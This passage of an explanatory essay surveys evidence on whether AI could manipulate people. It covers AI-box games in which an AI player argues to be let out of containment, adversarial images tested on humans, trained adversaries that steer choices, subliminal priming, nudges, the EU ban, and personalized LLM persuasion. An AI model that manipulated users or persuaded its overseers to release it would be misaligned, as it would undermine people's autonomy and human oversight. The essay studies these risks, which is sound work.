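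The rules also take away a real guard's best defenses, waiting a day before deciding and asking a colleague. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a losing AI player describes a gatekeeper who recovered some of this protection by acting like a bureaucracy, pretending to check with people and declaring proposals illegal. This made everything take three times as long, and the AI stayed in its box. But it had little need to get out by then, because the gatekeeper had granted it the databases of 500 hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones.

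Even rare successes would matter to someone guarding a real system. If each of 100 guards independently had a 1 percent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one gave in would be about 63 percent. On the other hand, prisoners very rarely talk their way out of prisons, where security is far from perfect but doesn't rely on the willpower of one guard who has promised to keep listening.

### Values outside their normal range

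An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system make a mistake. In a typical case, a photograph of an elephant is changed so slightly that a person would dismiss the changes as noise, yet an image classifier confidently labels it a clock. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, thinks human values probably have the same weakness.

He starts from the observation that learning systems tend to behave sensibly on inputs like those that shaped them and unpredictably on others. Evolution and upbringing shaped human values in a narrow range of situations, so we should expect these values to make sense only in a small region of possible inputs, with hard-to-define borders and a lot of bad behavior all around it. A powerful AI searching for whatever people respond to would be likely to leave that region. This picture is much more pessimistic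 than the usual one, in which people are basically sound apart from a few rare bugs.

Dai points out that the AI need not be hostile. An AI sincerely trying to learn what its user wants most could end up finding what the user can't resist, such as a far more addictive version of social media. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral ideas no longer applied. If someone asked it for help with philosophy, it might produce a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. A hostile AI would have the further advantage that its success is easy to measure, since it only has to check whether the target now behaves as intended.

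Other AI safety researchers replied to Dai in several ways. One reply was that people have quick intuitions but can also reason explicitly, which should let them notice that something is wrong. Their intuitions may well be terrible in unfamiliar surroundings, but careful thought has worked in places very unlike those in which humans evolved. An image classifier, by contrast, fails on pictures almost identical to the ones it learned from.

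Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree, but he doubted that this would be enough. Both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way toward what they already want, or people can feel so sure of one that they disregard the other. The check may stop most human manipulators but fail against a much stronger search for weaknesses. Dai suggested that even human manipulators got past it in cults and Nazism. He also thought that explicit reasoning has its own adversarial examples, which are compelling but mistaken arguments, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would eventually reason their way back to the truth.

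Another critic asked what it could mean for values to be wrong. A classifier is wrong if it mislabels a picture of an elephant, but there is no outside standard to judge a person's values by. The critic added that if people can recognize that their values have misfired, they aren't really vulnerable, and if they can't, the problem has no solution. Dai replied that some values are plainly less arbitrary than others, and that a value with a deep justification has a better claim to be someone's own than one produced by a cosmic ray hitting a neuron.

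The critic's dilemma also overlooks that people can recover later. Allan Brooks, the recruiter who spent three weeks believing in his mathematical discovery, recognized the mistake after a second chatbot reviewed it. He was vulnerable, but the problem still had a solution, though it came late. The argument about explicit reasoning is harder for Dai to answer. His examples show that whole populations can go badly wrong, but through years of propaganda, fear and social pressure, which is quite different from a single input that sends a healthy mind off course. Whether such inputs exist is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to look for them in simple cases.

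### Altered images

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to build adversarial images that would fool people. Nobody can calculate directly how to fool a brain, because that would require knowing its wiring. But images that fool several neural networks often fool another one that the attacker has never seen, so the researchers treated the brain as one more unseen network.

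They used ten networks and gave each a front layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. For each picture *X*, they then searched for an altered picture *X*′ that minimized

−log *P*(target | *X*′),

where *P* is the probability that the networks assign to the wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. No pixel could change by more than 32 steps on its 255-step brightness scale. Viewers could see the changes but, given time, would still call the picture a cat.

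Thirty-eight people saw pictures altered to fool a neural network for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by flickering patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two animals or two vegetables. Most made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check that the alterations weren't just damaging the image, the researchers also added them upside down, which barely affects a network. On cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did worse with the alteration the right way up than upside down. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an airplane altered toward "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the targeted animal more often than chance would explain.

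With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the extra error rate from brief viewing at 4 to 9 percentage points, in what appears to be the same group of 38 people. Another 50 people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. Their error rate was 13.5 percent with the alterations and 8.9 percent with the flipped alterations, and the researchers accept that some of this difference could come from the alterations covering important parts of the picture.

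Their main experiments avoided that problem. Nearly 1,200 people saw two almost identical versions of one picture, for as long as they wanted, and chose the one that looked more like a given target. In the most convincing experiment, the two pictures might be of the same omelet, with one altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People were sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Since the pictures were the same for both questions, people couldn't do well by always choosing the more distorted one.

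People's choices matched the networks' predictions about 53 to 57 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even alterations of at most two brightness steps had an effect. In the omelet-style experiment, people followed these alterations in 52 percent of trials, compared with 85.3 percent for a neural network that had not been used to make the images.

An earlier critique, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images was weak, varied a lot from person to person, and dropped to near chance under tighter controls. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as color. This criticism applies to studies like Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), which found that people can anticipate a machine's label. Someone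 can know that a machine will call a pattern of stripes a school bus without seeing a bus. The criticism applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' paired images, whose alterations were too faint to support much guessing, but it is still a good reason not to expect large effects.

These effects fall far short of controlling anyone's values. Participants still recognized an omelet as an omelet. They slightly favored one of two pictures when they had to choose, and nobody tested whether this bias affected anything they did afterward. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to look more trustworthy, but they acknowledge that they don't know whether the method works on anything but physical categories. A tiny bias could still matter if it reached millions of voters, but it would change the votes only of people who were nearly indifferent.

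### Steering choices with a trained adversary

Attacks on people's choices have worked better than attacks on their perceptions, and choices are closer to values. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first trained a small neural network to predict what people would do next in a simple task, using records of people doing the task normally. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices. Training the adversary on a simulated person allowed far more attempts than any real person would have sat through.

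In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a happy or sad face depending on whether the choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so neither was better overall. It still got 157 people to choose its target square 70 percent of the time. It assigned rewards to the target square often at first, and once people had settled on the target, it assigned the other square's rewards to turns when they were unlikely to switch.

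The adversary used the same method as the prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion*. The players chose reasonably, because the preferred square really had paid better whenever they looked. The adversary controlled what they saw, so it didn't need to find a flaw in their reasoning.

Humans can do the same thing without a neural network. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, ran a competition on this task and concluded that mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological principles do. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the winning team's account, *Behind RaCaS*. The team noticed that test players kept saying they had figured out the logic, so it designed a program that offered a predictable pattern on one side and removed it when the player strayed. The program achieved 69.8 percent, the best result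 in a competition with 3,521 participants. A fixed schedule that ignored the player's choices managed about 64 percent. The trained adversary therefore did no better than people working from a hunch, though it was a small program by current standards and so simple a task may leave little room for improvement.

In Dezfouli and colleagues' second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the individual player. People made 11.7 errors on average in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

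The third task was a ten-round trust game. Each round, the human investor received 20 units and could send some to a trustee. The experimenter tripled this amount, and the trustee chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings as trustee repaid generously early on to build trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The researchers also successfully trained a version to equalize the two players' earnings, so the same technique can steer people toward a fair outcome.

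Some people may be easier to steer than others. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, fitted very small networks to human choices and examined what an adversary changes in them. In the two-square task, the adversary changed how the modeled person responded to unrewarded choices but not to rewards. A modeled person's earlier behavior partly predicted how far the adversary could shift them (a correlation of −0.60). An attacker could use such a measure to choose victims. So far, though, it describes only models of people, and the people themselves may differ.

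A preference between two squares is easy to change, and the players had no reason to care about it before the experiment. None of these experiments tried to move people away from a choice they already valued. The trust game comes closest to real life, since swindlers have long made early payouts to win their victims' trust.

### What stands in the way of control

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence in the universe could construct ten words that would make him kill himself. He is very probably right, and his example is a good test of the idea of arbitrary control. For any action a body can perform, some brain state would bring it about, but there may be nothing a person could read or hear that would produce that state. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to insert light-sensitive proteins and shine light onto the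 exposed brain. A seizure is also a breakdown of normal function, which is surely easier to cause than a coordinated action like picking up an axe.

Caplan's example is often part of a broader argument about narrow channels. However intelligent an AI is, it has only so much information about its target and only so many ways to act, much as a superb chess player with half the usual pieces can lose to a mediocre one. The outgoing channel is wider than it looks. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words there are about 10⁴³ possible ten-word messages. The incoming channel is the real bottleneck, because the attacker would have to know which of these messages works, if any does, and can try very few of them on a living person. (An attacker who could copy and restart a digital mind would not have this problem.)

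An attack that works on one mind may fail on another that behaves similarly, just as an attack on Windows will usually fail on Linux even if the two computers show identical screens. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option gives. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73 percent of the time, but got the simulated human to choose it only 58 percent of the time. Differences between people seem to offer less protection. The adversary that reached 70 percent was trained on data from 484 other people, and the one that caused extra errors ran without observing its targets' play.

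The brain may also be chaotic, like weather, so that tiny errors in measuring its present state grow until a forecast is worthless. Better measurement would then help little. If errors grew tenfold every minute, measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three minutes. This would be a serious obstacle for a persuader who wants to say one sentence today and get an exact action next week, but much less of one for a persuader who can watch the result and adjust, as the adversary in the two-square task did on every turn.

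The last argument for a low ceiling comes from a 2025 study in which Kobi Hackenburg, Paul Röttger and others had 24 language models write political messages of about 200 words and showed them to nearly 26,000 Americans. According to Bocconi University, an average message moved opinion by 5.77 points, about as much as one written by a human, and the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones. That advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic. Their best-fitting curve predicted that a model ten times larger than the largest at the time would move opinion by less than one additional point.

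A page of text apparently has limited power to persuade, whoever writes it. But the study tested single messages from models not trained to persuade. Conversation and training for persuasion have since produced larger effects without a bigger model, so the flat curve is a poor guide to the limits of persuasion as a whole.

Most of these obstacles apply to a persuader that has to succeed quickly, precisely and with a stranger. Together they make arbitrary control through words very unlikely. They are much weaker against a charismatic adviser who talks with each person every day, sees what works, and needs only to influence how people's views change over time. Nobody has shown that AI can do this across a population, but it would not require a hidden weakness in the human mind, and none of the arguments that persuasion is tightly limited rules it out.

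## Influence below awareness and whether it replicates

An attacker who could influence people without their noticing wouldn't need to be persuasive. Psychologists have looked for influence of this kind since the 1880s, and several of their most famous results disappeared when someone repeated the experiment. Part of the trouble is that people run different claims together. A person may fail to see a stimulus at all, like a word that flashes by too fast to read. Or she may see it and miss its effect on her, like the customer who buys the fruit at eye level. Either can happen without changing any behavior that matters. (AI researchers also use the term "subliminal learning" for one model picking up traits from another model's output, which is a different thing.)

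### Subliminal advertising

In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" at cinema audiences for 1/3,000 of a second. He said that more than 45,000 people had sat through the test, and that popcorn sales had risen by 58 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18 percent. The cinema's manager later said that no such test had taken place. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* reports that nobody could replicate the result, and that Vicary confessed after five years that it was "a gimmick". *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, from the advertising trade group 4A's, describes a demonstration in January 1958 for members of Congress and the Federal Communications Commission. The popcorn message flashed every five seconds during a television program, and nobody saw it.

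Later researchers tested commercial products. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991) recruited 237 people who wanted a better memory or more self-esteem and gave them tapes sold for one purpose or the other. The researchers varied the labels independently of the contents, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape. After a month, neither kind of tape had produced its claimed effect. Everyone had improved a little on both measures, as people tend to when they expect to. The visible label had more influence than the hidden message, as more than a third of participants believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

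In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) found evidence for a much more modest claim. During a visual detection task, a screen flashed either "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, or the meaningless "Npeic Tol" 25 times. People then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The brand name made them more likely to choose the iced tea, but only if they were thirsty. This is easier to believe than Vicary's story because the flashes only had to influence a choice between two drinks, made moments later by someone who already wanted one.

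Even so, the effect of subliminal brand priming may not be real. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice* reports an experiment with 230 people in which some results hinted at an effect under thirst. A second experiment put all 146 participants in the thirsty condition, where the effect should have been strongest, and found none. Two experiments can't rule out a small effect, but they give advertisers little reason to pay for subliminal priming.

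### The slow walkers

In the best-known study of unnoticed influence, from 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows had students rearrange scrambled sentences. Some students' sentences contained clearly visible words associated with old age, and those students then walked more slowly down the corridor as they left. Psychologists call this priming, when exposure to one thing changes a person's response to something later. Of 19 students questioned afterward, only one seemed aware that the words might have influenced them.

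Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students, twice as many as in the original, and replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors. Students who had read the old-age words covered the distance in 6.27 seconds and the others in 6.39, so the words did not slow them down. The students who read those words were also partly aware of the theme, since they chose the picture of an old person more often than chance would predict when asked which of four kinds of people the words had been about.

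Doyen and colleagues suspected that the original experimenters had known who was supposed to walk slowly. They recruited ten new experimenters and told half to expect primed students to slow down and the other half to expect them to speed up. The experimenters then timed 50 students by stopwatch while the sensors also ran.

| What experimenters expected of primed students | Timed by | Primed (seconds) | Not primed (seconds) |
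|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

Each group of experimenters recorded the result it expected when timing the students with a stopwatch. According to the sensors, primed students did slow down, but only when the experimenter expected them to. Fifty students is a small sample, so this result needs the same caution as the original. If the result is right, something the students didn't notice did influence them, probably the experimenter's manner at least as much as the word list.

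Other priming results have also failed to replicate. Researchers had reported that people answer more general-knowledge questions correctly after thinking about professors than after thinking about soccer hooligans. In *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, David Shanks and colleagues tried to reproduce this in nine experiments and failed.

### How researchers test awareness

The obvious way to find out whether people saw something is to ask them. But people who caught a glimpse may say no unless they are sure. Researchers therefore also use forced choices, in which people have to guess, for instance, whether a hidden word was a noun or a verb. The usual score is

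*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Someone who answers "noun" to 60 percent of the nouns and 40 percent of the verbs scores about 0.5, while someone who is purely guessing scores zero on average.

A near-zero score on an awareness test in a small study is weak evidence that nobody saw anything. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a review of 67 experiments on unconscious learning whose researchers had all concluded that participants were unaware. When the reviewers pooled the awareness tests, they found that participants were slightly aware. The average test would have detected real awareness only about one time in five.

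Many researchers have tried to avoid this problem by testing everyone, keeping only the people who score zero or below on awareness, and checking whether the stimulus still affected them. Shanks shows that this can manufacture an unconscious effect from nothing. He simulated 200 people whose response to a stimulus and awareness of it both came from a single quantity *S*, how much they had taken in:

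response = 100*S* + 30*e*₁
awareness = 0.3*S* + *e*₂

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are random measurement errors, and *S* averages 1. The model includes no unconscious influence, since a person with no awareness apart from error (*S* = 0) would also show no response on average. But when Shanks selected the simulated people who scored zero or less on awareness, their average response was 64, compared with 101 for the whole group. Most of them had some awareness, but random error had lowered their scores on the awareness test. That error didn't affect the other measurement, so their responses were closer to average than their awareness scores were. This is regression to the mean, and it gets worse as the awareness test gets noisier. If researchers decided who was "unaware" by tossing a coin, the unaware group would respond as strongly, on average, as everyone else.

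Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, used simulations to argue that Shanks had overestimated the problem. Researchers still disagree. Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, brought together 32 researchers, including Shanks, to vote on how to run such experiments. Nearly all wanted both a forced choice and a report of what the person experienced. They reached a compromise on selecting data after the experiment. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, reject that compromise. In their data, even on trials where people reported seeing nothing, they could still identify stimuli well enough to be a concern.

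Schmidt and colleagues prefer experiments in which awareness and influence move in opposite directions. With some stimuli, lengthening the gap between a hidden shape and the pattern that masks it makes the shape harder to see but increases its effect on responses. If the effect depended on seeing the shape, it should shrink instead. Such results are much better evidence because they don't require proof that awareness was exactly zero.

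### What holds up

Masked priming is the effect with the best record. In *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation* (1996), Greenwald, Draine and Abrams showed people a string of consonants, then a word for 17 to 50 milliseconds, then more consonants. The consonants made the word difficult or impossible for almost everyone to see. People then had about half a second to classify a visible word as pleasant or unpleasant. They made more mistakes when one word was pleasant and the other unpleasant, such as "vomit" before "happy".

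The hidden word's influence was strong when the visible word began 67 milliseconds after it, but had mostly gone once the gap exceeded 100 milliseconds. Words that people could see still had an effect at 400 milliseconds, the longest gap tested. A visible pair of words also changed how strongly people responded to the next pair, but a hidden pair did not. Greenwald and colleagues estimated the effect for someone with zero awareness by fitting a line through all participants' scores. Noise in the awareness test can inflate that estimate too, but noise does not easily explain the difference in timing between hidden and visible words.

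Masked priming also requires the viewer's attention. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) found that it vanished in a number-comparison task when people weren't paying attention at the moment of the flash.

The effects are small as well as short. In *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025) reexamined five experiments in which people classified words by grammar. A hidden word of the same grammatical type sped up their answers by 5 to 17 milliseconds, or 1 to 3 percent of the 600 milliseconds or so that quick responses to words usually take. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also pooled the awareness tests from experiments like these and found that people identified the "invisible" words at better than chance. Some of this small effect may therefore depend on people faintly seeing the words.

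### Nudges

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or making them much more expensive. Enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out is the standard example. People can usually see a nudge, but they may not notice that it affected them.

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to put the average nudged person ahead of about 67 percent of people who had not been nudged. Later that year Maximilian Maier, Shanks and others reanalyzed the same data, correcting for publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than failed ones. The average effect fell to 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of fewer than 52 percent, and the data were compatible with no average effect.

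Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided most of that problem in a comparison also published in 2022, because they had the complete records of two American organizations that test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the behavior it was meant to encourage by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. So the typical nudge probably works, but far less well than published studies suggest.

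Maier and colleagues also found that effects differed widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if most do very little.

### What a machine might find

Weak effects in the laboratory are poor evidence that strong ones don't exist. Psychologists have tested a tiny number of stimuli, mostly chosen by hunch, on small groups. An experiment with 30 people in each of two groups will usually miss an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. Reliably detecting a shift from 50% to 51% in the share of people who choose an option takes about 80,000 people. A popular app can easily test that many, but almost no laboratory can.

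Researchers can miss an effect by testing for it at the wrong time, as happened with masked priming. According to Greenwald and colleagues, nearly all earlier studies had left more than 250 milliseconds between the hidden word and the visible one, and by then the effect had gone. A program that tried every interval would have found it quickly.

But a bigger search has diminishing returns. If the effects of different stimuli follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations better than average, and the best of a million about 4.9. If the effects of hidden words had a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, the best of a million would speed up a response by only about 25 milliseconds more than an average word. A search could do much better if a few stimuli lay far outside the curve, or if the system learned from each trial what to try next. Nobody has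 published a search of this scale on people. The altered images that neural networks helped design moved people's choices by only a few percentage points, though the networks had no human responses to learn from.

The brain also limits how much unseen stimuli can influence people. Even a better-chosen word must act within about a tenth of a second on someone who is paying attention, and it seems to have no lasting effect. An ordinary phone screen can flash a word quickly enough, since it can show a single image for 17 milliseconds or less. But the app would have to time the flash just before a tap, and it would mostly influence hasty choices between options the person liked about equally. This method seems very unlikely to change a person's politics.

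None of these limits applies to influences that people see but don't recognize as influences. A default stays on the screen until someone changes it, and an app can adjust rankings, wording and timing for each user and keep whatever works. Such a search could exploit the wide variation among nudges. The adversary in the two-square game also worked this way, using rewards that everyone could see.

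### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*) or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Act's preamble says subliminal stimuli include sounds, images and video that people cannot perceive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones.

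Using such a technique breaks the law only if the system also aims to distort people's behavior materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, stresses that all the conditions must hold at once. Because an effect is sufficient, the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, for example when a system discovers a manipulative tactic on its own while learning to keep people's attention.

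The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that national security uses are exempt. Research before a product reaches the market is also exempt, but Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says this exemption does not cover real-world testing, so it would not protect a company that searched for manipulative stimuli by experimenting on its own users.

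On present evidence, the subliminal techniques covered by the ban barely work. Speeding up a key press by 10 milliseconds or switching someone's choice from water to iced tea falls far short of significant harm. Banning these techniques still makes sense as a precaution, because it places little burden on honest businesses, which have no need to flash invisible messages. Europe's broadcasting rules are simpler and prohibit subliminal techniques in commercial communications, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* mentions.

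The part about manipulation addresses a more realistic danger but will be harder to enforce. If an app's design raised the share of users making a harmful choice by 1.4 percentage points, then among a million users, 14,000 would have chosen differently because of it. None of them could show that the design had changed their choice, and most would sincerely deny it. The best evidence would be a comparison between users who saw the design and users who didn't, and often only the company that ran it would have the results.

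## Denying manipulators a detailed model of the person

A swindler who knows that a man was recently widowed can tell him more convincing lies than one who knows only his phone number. Keeping personal data private should therefore weaken tailored manipulation, because tailoring requires a model of the target, and a model requires data. The evidence for both premises is mixed, and the argument doesn't cover influence that works on nearly everyone.

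### How much tailoring helps

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated a social or political question online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than when they debated a human who didn't have it. This is the figure people quote most often. It would raise an even chance of reaching a given level of agreement to about 64 percent.

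But this compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it. Even without the data, GPT-4 had 21.9 percent higher odds than the humans, though that could be chance. To isolate the effect of personalization, GPT-4 with the data has to be compared with GPT-4 without it. The odds were 48.7 percent higher with the data, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 percent lower to 127.6 percent higher. The original article called this difference significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction*, attributing it to a calculation error. Human debaters who received the same data did no better than those who didn't.

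Dalmiere and colleagues misread the 81.2 percent as the effect of personalization and used it to calculate how many participants their experiment needed. The GPT-4 texts in that experiment were personalized but did no better than neutral text.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), by Sandra Matz and colleagues, reports stronger evidence that personalization makes messages more persuasive. The researchers had ChatGPT write short messages to match people's psychological profiles, and the matched messages did better in 30 of 33 tests, significantly so in 20. In many of these tests, people rated how persuasive a message seemed, and such ratings are easier to change than opinions.

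The large political experiments have found little benefit from personalization. In their 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods: telling the model what the person thought and why, training models on personalized conversations, and training a second model to pick the best reply for each person. The average gain was less than half a point, and no single method added more than one point to an effect of 8.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no evidence that tailored messages beat one generic message, and an experiment on AI filters also found no benefit from personalization.

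Experiments on personalized persuasion can easily mislead if they have no comparison group that gets untailored messages. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) describe four election experiments by Lin and colleagues. In three, the chatbot personalized its answers for everyone, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. The fourth included people who got no personalization, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant.

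Tailoring can also backfire. Yazan and colleagues had 407 people decide whether to approve a budget for an imaginary flood barrier, and then had an assistant argue against the experts' advice. Some versions of the assistant said they would explain things in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies. When the assistant's tone was neutral, this made it less persuasive, though a skilled manipulator wouldn't announce the tailoring. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals for donations beat generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals personalized to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both. This suggests that giving an attacker false data might protect people better than giving none. The benefit would be limited, because an attacker who distrusts the data can go back to the generic message.

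Older research on persuasion is just as divided. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) reviewed 702 experiments and found that matching messages to people's goals, needs or values made the messages more persuasive, with an average correlation of about 0.20. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) put the typical effect of a design choice at about 0.10. They found that an option that works better on average may well do worse the next time, even when researchers specify the conditions under which it should work.

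Tailoring can help only if different people respond to different things. In the contest with champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues split the listeners into 49 groups by demographics, politics and psychology. The AI had a clear lead over humans in 45 of them, and its general approach was the same throughout: supplying a lot of information. If one approach works on almost everybody, an attacker loses little by not knowing who is listening.

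These results may understate what tailoring can do. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) describe their failure to find a benefit from demographic tailoring as a probable lower bound, because they tested one model with one set of instructions. Tailoring may also work better over many messages. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found that people didn't rate individual messages about exercise higher when the messages matched their personality, but those who received a larger share of matched messages viewed the messages more favorably overall. Nobody has tested the most important case, a persuader who uses months of personal data over months of conversation.

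### Persuading without a model of the listener

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the first premise more directly, with a game that sometimes hides the target's knowledge and values from the persuader. The game has three policy proposals, each with good or bad effects on three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development. The persuader knows all the effects and the target knows only some. To win, the persuader has to reveal the facts that make its own proposal look best to this particular target and withhold the rest. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in half the games, and had to ask or guess in the others.

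| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind visible | Humans, hidden | Humans, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that decides rationally | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Withholding data protected the rational program well. The success rate of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell from 65 percent to 6 percent, no better than it would have achieved by revealing facts at random. The program answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and o3 tended to reveal facts before it had learned enough to choose among them.

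o3 also rarely asked people about their knowledge or values, only 0.4 times per game in the role-playing games with hidden minds, but it still succeeded about half the time. People may have helped by volunteering information, for example by asking which option would be best for the environment. They were also willing to go along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. Moore and colleagues found that the role-players almost never chose worse than the program would have on the same information, so o3's success doesn't seem to come from fooling them.

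The last row of the table gives more support for privacy as a defense, but it rests on 41 games with o3, and the difference between 43 and 94 percent is no longer statistically significant under looser rules for excluding games. o3 is also old by now. A newer model may be better at asking the right questions first, so hiding the target's mind would protect even the rational program less.

### What a little data gives away

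The second premise, that a model of a person needs data about that person, is true, but sometimes very little data is enough. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it for facts such as their age, sex, income, occupation and location. Its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a maneuver that drivers associate with Melbourne. Software that strips names and places from text helped only partly, because it leaves in clues like that one.

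Because the researchers didn't have the users' real details, they had human readers infer them from the same profiles and used only the answers the readers were fairly sure of. The 85 percent figure therefore applies to people whose comments contained usable clues, and someone who posts only about chess openings may be safe.

Personality is harder to infer. *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies and found that digital footprints predict only about 5 percent of the variation in personality, a correlation of roughly 0.22. An attacker using a predictor that good to guess which of two random people is more extraverted would be right about 57 percent of the time. The review also found that, after allowing for flawed methods, inferring a personality and tailoring a message to it had almost no effect. An earlier study, *Psychological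 targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, reported up to 40 percent more clicks and 50 percent more purchases from advertisements matched to personality. Dean Eckles and others objected that the advertising platform decided who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed from the start.

An attacker can easily infer a person's age and city, but these hardly help with persuasion. The attacker has trouble inferring personality, which was expected to help more.

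### Simulated individuals

An attacker might build a simulated copy of a person to rehearse on instead of relying on a list of traits. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. On a standard social survey, the copies matched people's answers about 69 percent of the time. People matched their own answers from two weeks earlier 81 percent of the time, so the copies predicted people's answers 85 percent as well as people reproduced their own. Copies based only on age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71 percent on this relative measure, so most of the accuracy was available without the interview.

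A model can achieve high accuracy of this kind while poorly predicting how individuals differ. If 90 percent of people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes will be right 90 percent of the time but can't tell anyone apart. In 2025, Olivier Toubia, Tianyi Peng and others tested AI copies of people who had each answered about 500 questions. Across 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the copies' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2. The detailed data improved predictions of how people differ from each other, but barely improved predictions of what a particular person would answer.

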